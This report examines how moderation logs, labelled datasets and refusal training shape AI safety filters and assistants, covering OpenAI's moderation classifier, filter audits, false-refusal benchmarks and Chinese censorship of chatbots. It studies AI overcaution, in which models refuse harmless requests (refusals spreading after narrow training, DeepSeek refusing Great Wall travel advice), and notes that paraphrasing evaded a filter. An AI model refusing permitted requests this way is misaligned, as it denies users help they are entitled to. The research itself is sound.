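These datasets contain annotators' ratings, so they don't prove that moderation logs have the same problem. But moderators also judge short texts quickly, often without knowing the author, and many use word filters that can't take dialect into account. A developer would have no obvious way to check for the problem in a log without information about authors.

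### Judging facts and judging violations

Moderators' decisions may be better training data than annotators' labels in one respect, because moderators decide whether a comment breaks a rule. Developers often ask annotators a factual question instead, such as whether the comment contains a slur, and let software apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that asking people whether a rule was broken gives different answers from applying the rule to their factual labels.

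The researchers invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a list of dogs allowed in an apartment building and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For every set, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had two groups judge them, with 20 people from each group judging each one. The first group only said which features were present, and the researchers counted any prohibited feature as a violation. The second group read the rules and said whether the picture or comment broke them.

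The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, although logically the results should have matched. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of the individual meals but 3.5% of the comments, so the effect was weakest in the setting closest to content moderation.

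Missing context does not explain the difference. A gap remained when the researchers told the first group the purpose of the question, for example that comments should be respectful. The share of comments with a significant difference even rose, to about 10%. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when declaring a violation because a mistake could harm somebody, whereas a wrong answer to a factual question only misdescribes a picture.

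Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher than models trained on direct judgements. In all four settings, they flagged more pictures or comments that people had judged acceptable under the rules. The average loss of accuracy was about as large as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding at least half of the training data. For comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. However, the comment models varied a lot between training runs, and not every test on them found a significant difference.

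The bus comment shows that the two questions can have different answers. Nearly everyone would say it contains a slur, so it would count as breaking a rule against slurs. But many of the same people would probably say its author didn't break a rule against hateful comments.

A moderation log contains both kinds of judgement. Human moderators' decisions resemble the direct judgements, although a tired volunteer with a long queue may be less generous than a paid participant in a study. But a bot that removes every comment containing a forbidden word makes a factual check and applies a rule automatically. Since bots take so many of the actions on Reddit, a developer who wants human judgement would have to separate bot removals from human ones, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues' dataset doesn't allow this.

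### Relabelling

If the labels are the problem, a developer can have people judge the comments again. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rules, under conditions that limit bias, instead of reusing old decisions. If that costs too much, a developer can at least collect such judgements for a test set to check whether a model is too harsh. Balagopalan and colleagues also suggest training an existing model further on a smaller set of direct judgements.

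The best evidence that relabelling works comes from research on dialect. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried several methods that change the training process or the selection of data but not the labels. These did little to stop models from associating African American English with toxicity. The researchers then corrected the labels using automatic translations into the English more typical of white writers. This weakened the association more, even though the new labels were imperfect.

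Human relabelling can be inexpensive. For the prevalence study, three online workers judged each comment, each paid $1.50 per 30 comments. Relabelling all 2.8 million removed comments at that rate would cost about $425,000. If about 1% of them mention moderators, relabelling only those would cost around $4,000. A developer could use phrase scores like those in *Decoding the Rule Book* to find the words that a classifier penalises most, then have the comments that contain them relabelled.

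Finding suitable people takes more effort. In a trial run of the prevalence study, only 8 of 20 workers passed the test at the end of their training. The workers also saw each comment without its thread, so they could not have recognised an insult that depends on the previous comment, or a rude-looking comment that was a joke between friends. Showing them the thread would make every judgement slower and more expensive.

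Automatic relabelling is cheaper but can repeat the original mistake. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert published more than 40,000 removed comments, sorted by the norm each had probably broken. The sorting was done by a statistical model, based on which words tend to occur together. A comment that quotes a slur to condemn it shares many words with comments that use the slur as an attack, so it could easily end up in the same category.

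The "keep" examples need relabelling as well. The prevalence study estimates that about 6% of the comments left up in 2016 and 2017 broke one of the eight widespread norms. If a developer corrected only the labels on removed comments, the model would still learn from the "keep" examples that some personal attacks and slurs are acceptable.

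## Refusals and safety filters in language models

The classifiers trained on subreddits' removals penalised harmless words that often appear near abuse. Filters made for AI systems have had the same fault, even when their developers paid people to label the training examples. OpenAI's moderation classifier is a useful example for understanding why, because Markov and colleagues describe in detail how the company chose, labelled and checked its data.

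### How OpenAI built its classifier

Hateful threats made up only 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would turn up about two. OpenAI therefore scored a large random batch of user traffic with its latest model and had people label a mixture of random texts, texts that scored high in a harmful category, and texts that scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a test, about 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

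Somebody read every text that the team selected, unlike the "keep" examples in a moderation log, some of which nobody read. But hateful text that the model scored near zero reached a person only if it happened to be in the random sample, while harmless text that the model wrongly scored high had a good chance of reaching someone who could correct the mistake.

The annotators worked from detailed definitions, and OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss cases where they disagreed with its own auditors. To find the remaining errors, the team periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. Auditors checked a random portion of the texts where the model's prediction conflicted with the label. If more than 30% of the checked texts were mislabelled, people relabelled all the conflicting texts.

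This check finds labels that depart from the general pattern, so it misses mistakes that annotators make consistently. If annotators had marked every quoted slur as hateful, the models trained on the two halves would have predicted the same label. On a moderation log, the check would probably find careless removals and miss a hidden priority. It might even flag the correct decision of the one moderator who approved the bus comment after colleagues had removed everything like it.

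### Why the classifier flagged the names of groups

Early versions of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrases "black women." and "all immigrants." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues suggest that the classifier misjudged "all immigrants." because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. One of the other four warned that threatening to kill all immigrants would land the reader in jail. Even if all 21 labels were correct, the model could still learn to treat the phrase itself as a sign of hate.

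To find such phrases, the team deleted words from training texts until the model's score dropped below 0.8. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. The team concluded that about 97% of what was left was unsafe. But it judged this using other companies' filters and lists of keywords, which would probably count a slur as unsafe however the writer had used it.

To teach its classifier that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful without the other, OpenAI added training sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was labeled hateful if the subject was an ethnic group and safe if it was an object such as "black blanket". After OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples, the classifier's AUPRC for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC measures how well a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, and a perfect model scores 1.

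That is a gain in overall accuracy, which doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Adding 60,000 labelled examples of real traffic improved accuracy much more, to 0.843. Markov and colleagues say they could not fully eliminate the bias, and that the word "gay" might still raise a text's hate score. The templates also don't cover the difference between insulting a group and objecting to the insult, which matters for the bus comment.

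### What replaced it

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a replacement moderation model based on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new model scored 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test of 40 languages. It also handles images and has new categories for advice on committing crimes. OpenAI shut off access to the older models in October 2025. Its developer guide now shows how to request moderation scores along with an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra.

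OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) cites the 2022 paper for how the company collects and labels data. It repeats the warning about bias and describes the same template remedy, but gives figures only for an earlier version. OpenAI has published AUPRC scores for both models on what appears to be the same public test set.

| Category | 2022 model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
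| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Threatening hate | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The replacement is much better at recognising harassment and violence, but no better at recognising hate. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether it still over-flags the names of groups.

OpenAI has also developed a model that labels text by reading whatever policy a developer supplies, instead of relying on a fixed set of learned categories, as its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that the model is based on an internal tool that lets OpenAI change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands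 of good labels can still outperform the policy-reading model.

### Audits of filters and assistants

Outside researchers have found biases like the ones OpenAI describes. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) compared how often four commercial filters flagged comments about different groups. The filters were OpenAI's, Perspective, Google's Cloud Natural Language and Clarifai's. The gaps between groups were largest for sexual orientation, and OpenAI's filter had the largest gaps overall.

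Flagging rates can differ between groups without bias, because comments about one group may contain more abuse. Achara and Chhabra therefore also compared comments that portrayed the groups in similar terms, and OpenAI's filter still did worst. Google's Cloud filter looked the fairest, but it also flagged the most comments, and a filter that flags nearly everything treats all groups alike.

The filters were also sensitive to wording. After a language model paraphrased a set of political Reddit comments, OpenAI's filter flagged only 35% of those it had flagged before. Some paraphrases were milder, but only 16 of the 100 harmful comments that the researchers checked by hand had become harmless. OpenAI has since withdrawn the version they tested.

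Different filters also disagree with each other a great deal. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) compared nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments on American cable news. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.27. Only 0.03% of the comments were flagged by all nine classifiers, while about 17.5% were flagged by exactly one, so whether a platform flagged those comments would depend on which classifier it had picked. Eight of the nine started from the same BERT model but were trained on different public datasets. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the labels, though some may come from random variation in training.

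A model can also score highly by copying questionable labels. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) combined ten human-labelled datasets and trained a model on most of the combined data. On the rest, the model had a macro-F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's filter and 0.74 for Llama Guard. But one tweet labelled unsafe in the combined data is about tear gas at a Hong Kong protest where the crowd was yelling "peace and harmony". The new model also classified the tweet as unsafe, while Llama Guard did not.

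One of the ten datasets consists of 36,050 Reddit comments containing slurs. It labels 98% of them unsafe, including comments that its original categories mark as non-derogatory. A model trained on this data would probably label the bus comment unsafe too.

Guard models that depend on abusive wording should also miss prejudice expressed politely, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), Llama Guard 3 had F1 scores from 0 to 0.90 depending on the dataset. It detected toxic text well but stereotypes poorly.

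The largest audit of assistants themselves is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented in February 2026. They sent 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models, in 13 languages and through connections in 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 replies. They counted outright refusals separately from "soft moderation", which includes evasive and partial answers.

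Models refused sexual content most often, at 21.8%, compared with 8.5% for hate speech. The overall moderation rate was highest for prompts in Zulu (33.8%) and lowest for those in Portuguese (22.4%). German prompts drew the most outright refusals. Providers differed even more. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of the German prompts about sexuality, while GPT-4.1 moderated only 6.9%. Chinese models were much stricter than the others about Chinese topics.

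These rates don't measure false refusals. One prompt said that gay people are a burden to society, and a reply that strongly disagreed counted as soft moderation. The researchers' own classifier found soft moderation more than three times as often as Gemini or ChatGPT did when judging replies. The figures for outright refusals are easier to interpret, but both named models are well behind today's best. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models are overcautious in Zulu because they have seen little of it, which would be unrelated to anyone's labels.

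### Harmless requests that look harmful

To measure false refusals, researchers need harmless requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" A model that refuses both has probably reacted to the phrase "blow up".

XSTest, a widely used test from 2024, contains 250 harmless requests of this kind. OR-Bench, a later test, contains many more, generated automatically. A second language model usually grades the replies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses one to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer something else without answering the question. Both kinds of refusal count against the model being tested.

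Measured rates of false refusal depend heavily on the test. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) reports that a model trained to reduce false refusals answered 95% of the harmless requests in XSTest but only 73% of those in OR-Bench. A developer who used only XSTest might think the problem was nearly solved. Neither figure shows how often today's leading assistants refuse harmless requests.

Some false refusals occur because a harmless task involves sensitive text, even when no word is ambiguous. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tests such tasks, such as translating, rephrasing or judging the sentiment of a passage. Translating the bus comment is a task of this kind. The comment contains a slur, but the person asking for the translation isn't abusing anybody.

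There is less evidence about which groups false refusals affect. The filter audits suggest that groups defined by sexual orientation are affected, but assistants may behave differently from filters. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) inserts the names of different groups into otherwise identical requests. Using this method with harmless requests could answer the question, because any difference in refusals would come from the group's name.

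### What a model learns from narrow refusals

An assistant trained to refuse one narrow kind of request might learn a list of forbidden requests and otherwise behave as before. It might learn a surface cue, such as a word, and refuse harmless requests that contain it. Or it might become more likely to refuse requests in general.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 40,000 requests for political manipulation or propaganda, each paired with a refusal. They wanted the model to keep answering factual questions about politics. The table shows how its behaviour changed.

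| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful political requests | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Gives unsafe answers on general harm tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Refuses harmless requests in XSTest | 2% | 74% |

The model learned more than a list. Its refusals spread to harmful requests on other subjects, which a developer would welcome, and to harmless requests that merely look dangerous. But because everything in XSTest looks dangerous, the result doesn't show whether the model would also refuse requests that don't, such as one for a soup recipe. This version was also trained only on refusals, whereas a developer would normally include examples of requests that the assistant should answer.

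Kim and Kim's experiment is closer to ordinary practice. They trained base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Only the form of the refusals varied. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct test.

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
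|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the specific request | 80% | 5% |

Training on refusals with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" nearly halved the number of harmless requests that the model answered. The polite opening reduced it almost as much, so the main problem seems to be the repetition rather than the apology. If refusals always start the same way, the model can get those first words right by reacting to a single risky word. Kim and Kim examined which word most influenced the model's output on each of 79 harmless requests. It was a risky word in 48 requests after training with stock refusals, and in none after training with reasons only.

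The researchers also added the stock opening only to refusals of requests that contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but most of that drop came from having stock refusals in the data at all, since the rate for "money" fell to 42% even when they chose other words. With 50 test requests per word, the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

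Moderation logs often give no usable reason for a removal, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use removals to train a model to refuse. A reason such as "hate speech" names a rule without explaining how the comment broke it. The easiest response to pair with such an example is a stock refusal.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes that a training step that makes a model more likely to refuse one request also changes its response to other requests, especially those with similar internal representations. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are therefore affected most, but ordinary requests can be affected too. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model, its probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

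If this is right, learning a cue and becoming more likely to refuse in general differ only in how broad the effect is. *Refusal Steering* (2025) fits this explanation, although the researchers changed a model's internal activity directly instead of training it. They could make the model refuse more political prompts, but when they aimed for a refusal rate of 100%, it also refused most general prompts. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that reducing refusals on one topic could also reduce them on unrelated topics.

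How far refusals spread may also depend more on the kind of task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained to behave badly in one kind of task, such as tutoring, tended to do so across subjects, but much less in other kinds of task. The study concerns harmful answers, so applying it to refusals is a guess. If refusals spread the same way, a model trained not to write angry posts about politics might become reluctant to write angry posts about anything, but still answer questions about politics.

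The order of training also matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they could not answer. The models lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy when the safety training came first, but kept both when it came second.

Questioning a model can reveal some of what it has learned to refuse. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) did this with Tulu-3, whose training data is public, and found 83% of the topics that its developers had trained it to refuse. Just asking the model for a list found 77%. The researchers missed refusals that depended on the form of a request, such as an incomplete question, when they inserted topics into a fixed question. The method might reveal a hidden priority that took the form of a topic, such as criticism of game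 companies. A score based on known topics doesn't show how many related topics the model also refuses.

### Limiting the spread

The most direct way to reduce false refusals is to train the model on harmless counterparts of harmful requests. López-Ávila and colleagues rewrote harmful political requests as harmless ones on the same topic and added about 5,000 of these, with answers, to the training data. On new pairs, the model refused 4% of the harmless requests, down from 33%, and still refused 88% of the harmful ones, down from 92%. The same software generated the training and test pairs, so the improvement might be smaller for requests from real users.

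Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data also reduces unnecessary refusals, especially if the model being trained generates the answers. In one comparison, the model refused 15% of XSTest's harmless requests when the added answers came from another source, and 5% when it had generated them itself.

A moderation log contains comments that look offensive but that a moderator read and approved. A developer who fills the "keep" class with unreviewed comments, which Samory found to be mostly bland, leaves out the examples most likely to stop a model from refusing harmless requests.

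### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained an assistant to refuse requests using a platform's removal decisions, or compared such an assistant with one trained on the same posts after relabelling. The subreddit classifiers learned from real moderation decisions but don't answer requests. The refusal experiments used language models, but with requests chosen or written for the experiments.

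Predicting what an assistant would learn from a moderation log requires assuming that it would absorb moderators' mistakes as a classifier does. That seems likely for mistakes tied to a word or topic. OpenAI's classifier learned to flag "all immigrants." from 21 examples, if Markov and colleagues' explanation is right, and Kim and Kim changed how a model responded to "shoot" with about fifty examples. A model learns less from mistakes scattered at random across many subjects.

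One also has to assume that the resulting refusals would spread in a large commercial assistant as they do in small open models, which is much less certain. Developers of leading assistants train them on far more than 5,000 helpful answers, and helpful answers reduced the spread in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiments. So the indirect evidence makes false refusals plausible around any topic that moderators removed consistently, but developers can't use it to estimate how common those refusals would be.

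A fairly simple, direct experiment would be to turn the r/Games removals into requests and train two copies of one model on them, one with the moderators' labels and the other with new human labels. The refusals would need the same wording in both, since wording alone can double the rate of false refusals. The researcher would then ask each copy for help with a complaint to a game company, an appeal against a ban and a range of unrelated tasks, and repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds. A third copy, trained with the same number of wrong labels scattered at random, would show whether it matters which posts the moderators misjudged or only how many.

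## Chinese censorship as a test case

Evidence from China comes close to the missing experiment. Researchers have measured what censors delete from Chinese social media, how state control of the media affects the text that language models learn from, and which questions Chinese chatbots refuse. Different teams made these measurements in different years, so a resemblance between deletions and refusals doesn't prove that one caused the other.

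### What Chinese censors deleted

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services, using much the same method as the later audit of Twitter.

King and colleagues found that Chinese censors concentrated on posts about events that might lead to collective action, such as a protest. Posts that attacked the state, its leaders and its policies were no more likely to be removed than other posts, even when the attacks were vicious.

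To measure this, the researchers compared the share of posts that censors removed during a burst of discussion with the share they removed at other times. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the share rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events with potential for collective action, but fell by 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news. The researchers also measured some posts' attitudes to the state. Among these posts, censors removed about 80% during collective action events, whether they supported or criticised the state, and about 10% on other topics.

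One of these bursts followed the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, censorship rose sharply along with the number of posts, and King attributes the increase in censorship to the risk of protests. In 2014 the same three researchers tested the theory by submitting their own posts to Chinese sites and recording which ones the censors allowed, and they reached the same conclusion.

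A classifier trained on these deletions would learn to flag posts that show signs of a gathering. Whether a post praised or attacked the government would have almost no effect, so the classifier might well flag a message thanking the police for calming a protest. Someone who had read only the official rules against subversion would not expect this hidden priority.

Other scholars dispute this explanation. Some think the Communist Party mainly bans news that threatens its legitimacy. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) note that officials sometimes invite comments on a proposed policy, and criticism they asked for may stay up when unsolicited criticism would be deleted. A model trained on the deletions would learn the same pattern whichever explanation is right, but its developer could be wrong about how it would treat a new kind of criticism.

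Studies of deleted posts also miss whatever software blocks before publication. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, collects lists of keywords that trigger censorship on the Chinese internet. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt sorted the top 1,000 of these keywords and kept 582. They classified 206 as critical of the Party or criticised by it, 149 as sexual and 130 as pro-government. The pro-government keywords include "Xi Jinping" and "Communist Party", which censors block to prevent negative discussion. Because a keyword list blocks by topic, it can stop praise as well as criticism, even when nobody is planning a protest.

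People also avoid writing posts that could get them into trouble, so some dissent never reaches a censor. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) uses the academic term "authoritarian data problem" for the result. The more a state represses dissent, the fewer examples its software has to learn from, and the remaining examples are full of puns and coded language. Posts from X or Facebook could fill some of the gap, but adding such data didn't make up for it in simulations Law cites. Companies therefore still use human reviewers for ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes that censorship will fail, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

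### Questions about censored events

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) links the deletion studies to chatbots. Jennifer Pan worked on both, and based some of the new study's questions on events that censors had suppressed on social media. The other questions came from Human Rights Watch reports and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Only 14 of the 145 questions listed in the supplement came from the deletion studies.

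Every question had the form "Please tell me about...", followed by a person, event, organisation or law. Pan and Xu put the questions to nine models in Chinese, and also to eight of them in English, usually 100 times each. The table shows the results for Chinese. A "completely inaccurate" answer leaves out the key facts, such as a reply about the journalist Gao Yu that doesn't mention her arrest.

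| Model | Country | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (2023) | US | 3% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (2023) | US | 2% | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | US | 1% | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | US | 0% | 6–7% |
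| GPT-4o (2025) | US | 0% | 8% |

The difference in refusals is too large to be an accident of wording, but some of these replies may not be true refusals. Pan and Xu counted short replies as refusals if they contained phrases such as "I do not know" and "I do not have". A model that had never read about a protest might use the same phrases as one trained not to discuss it.

False answers are ambiguous too. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. The model could have learned the facts about Liu and suppressed them, or it could have produced a guess because his name was rare in its training data.

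To check whether Chinese models were just more cautious or less capable than American ones, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The government either allows discussion of these subjects or publicises its own account of them. Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and the difference from American models was much smaller. General caution or weak technology would have affected both kinds of question.

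However, this comparison can't rule out gaps in the training data. Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by finding information about it on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. So Chinese text about the less sensitive subjects is easy to find, and a model could have learned to discuss them from censored sources alone.

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If missing Chinese text were the main cause of the refusals, a Chinese model should answer far more freely in English, which has plenty of text about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Gaps in the training data may explain some of the refusals, but there must be another cause.

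Government rules are the most obvious possible explanation for the refusals. ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models, and it was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

The refusals can spread to harmless subjects. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the cause was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong, though the question didn't mention him.

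All these models are well behind today's, so the percentages don't describe current Chinese assistants.

### What censored text does to a model

Censorship could affect a model without anyone training it to refuse. Yang and Roberts studied this in 2021 using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. They trained one set on Chinese Wikipedia and another on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary, the two sets associated very different adjectives with concepts the Chinese Communist Party censors. But word embeddings don't answer questions, so they can't show whether a chatbot would refuse to.

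Ahmed and colleagues tested seven American models, none of which had to comply with Chinese rules. They asked the same questions in Simplified Chinese characters, used mainly in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The grammar and meaning stayed the same, but a model represents the two scripts differently and would have learned each from different websites. The questions covered censored keywords, detained dissidents and other sensitive subjects, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control.

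When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, food and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. Across all the sensitive subjects, six of the seven models gave more opinionated answers in Traditional characters, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them.

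The models refused 7,850 times in Simplified characters and 9,835 times in Traditional, the opposite of what we would expect if missing text led to refusals. Most of the difference came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. The most common reason for refusal was sexual content, which has little to do with Chinese politics. So the refusals don't follow mainland censorship, although the content of the answers seems to.

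Ahmed and colleagues also trained a classifier on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia to recognise censored writing. It correctly sorted 91% of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. For four models, it labelled significantly more answers as censored in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional. But for the two Claude models, it labelled a substantial share of the Traditional answers as censored and almost none of the Simplified ones. Either those models behave very differently from the others, or the classifier partly responds to writing style. Some models also treated the two scripts differently for ordinary nouns, so censorship can't explain every difference.

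The Chinese state censors text, but it also publishes a great deal of its own. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports finding this material in CulturaX, a public dataset used to train language models. About 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of them.

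Waight and colleagues then continued training Llama 2, an American model originally trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Articles from state-controlled media that the government had not scripted had a smaller effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country.

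Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into the same language, and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and about half the time when it wasn't. The team repeated the comparison with the models that were newest when the paper came out. Across 37 countries, models questioned in a country's own language also tended to favour governments with tighter control of the media.

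These experiments concern what the state adds to the training data, not what a model loses when censors delete posts. They also cannot show exactly how much state media shaped any commercial model. Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American AI companies.

Still, the studies fairly consistently show that a model trained on censored or state-approved text keeps answering, but its answers become blander or more favourable to the government. Someone looking only for refusals would miss this, just as they would miss the effects of filtering training data with a moderation log.

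### Training to pass a refusal test

Chinese developers also have a direct reason to train their models to refuse. The government's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures prohibit, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Companies must screen for illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it.

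A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before its public launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains that the Interim Measures are quite abstract. A technical standard gives developers more specific instructions. The version published in February 2024, TC260-003, calls for at least 500 test questions that a chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. In samples of these questions, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of the others. The 5% limit tests for false refusals, though which refusals count as false depends on the government's rules.

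A developer can train a model to pass this test without using any deleted posts, by writing refusals for the forbidden subjects and approved answers for the acceptable ones. In that case, the standard would explain why a model refuses to discuss a banned protest but readily describes Xi Jinping's career. The three Chinese models from 2023 came out before the standard, so it can't explain their results, but their developers already had to follow the Interim Measures or prepare for them.

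The regulator also audits models after launch. According to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote, these audits focused on "ensuring high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that companies had strengthened their filters and that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. The rules therefore affect training data as well as refusals. If a Chinese model's training data doesn't mention a protest, its developer may have deliberately left the subject out.

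There is some evidence that DeepSeek deliberately changed its R1 model. Global Voices, a citizen journalism site, cites a comparison by Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research organisation. R1 originally gave a detailed answer about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, with a slight official slant. An update about four months later gave a less detailed answer that defended China's position more strongly. The company is unlikely to have replaced most of the model's training text in that time, so a change in later training seems more probable. But this is a single example, and it doesn't show what DeepSeek trained on.

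### Filters that block finished answers

A chatbot can also fail to answer because separate software blocks the question or the reply, which may look to the user just like a refusal by the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues told the two apart in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) by decrypting the messages that five Chinese services exchanged with a web browser.

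Three experts on Chinese censorship helped write 80 questions likely to trigger it. Each question was translated so that it had versions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Every question was asked five times in March 2025. The table shows the share of questions that each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
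| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

These figures cover only blocking by external software, so despite Doubao's low rate, its model may have refused the other questions or given the official view. The rates also aren't comparable with Pan and Xu's, because the questions were different.

Four services always blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?" before the model began to answer. "May 35th" is code for 4 June, the date of the massacre. Other blocks happened while the model was answering. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, its server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

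In that case, the model answered the question, so neither missing text nor refusal training can explain the block. A new model trained on the replies that users saw would still learn to refuse the question.

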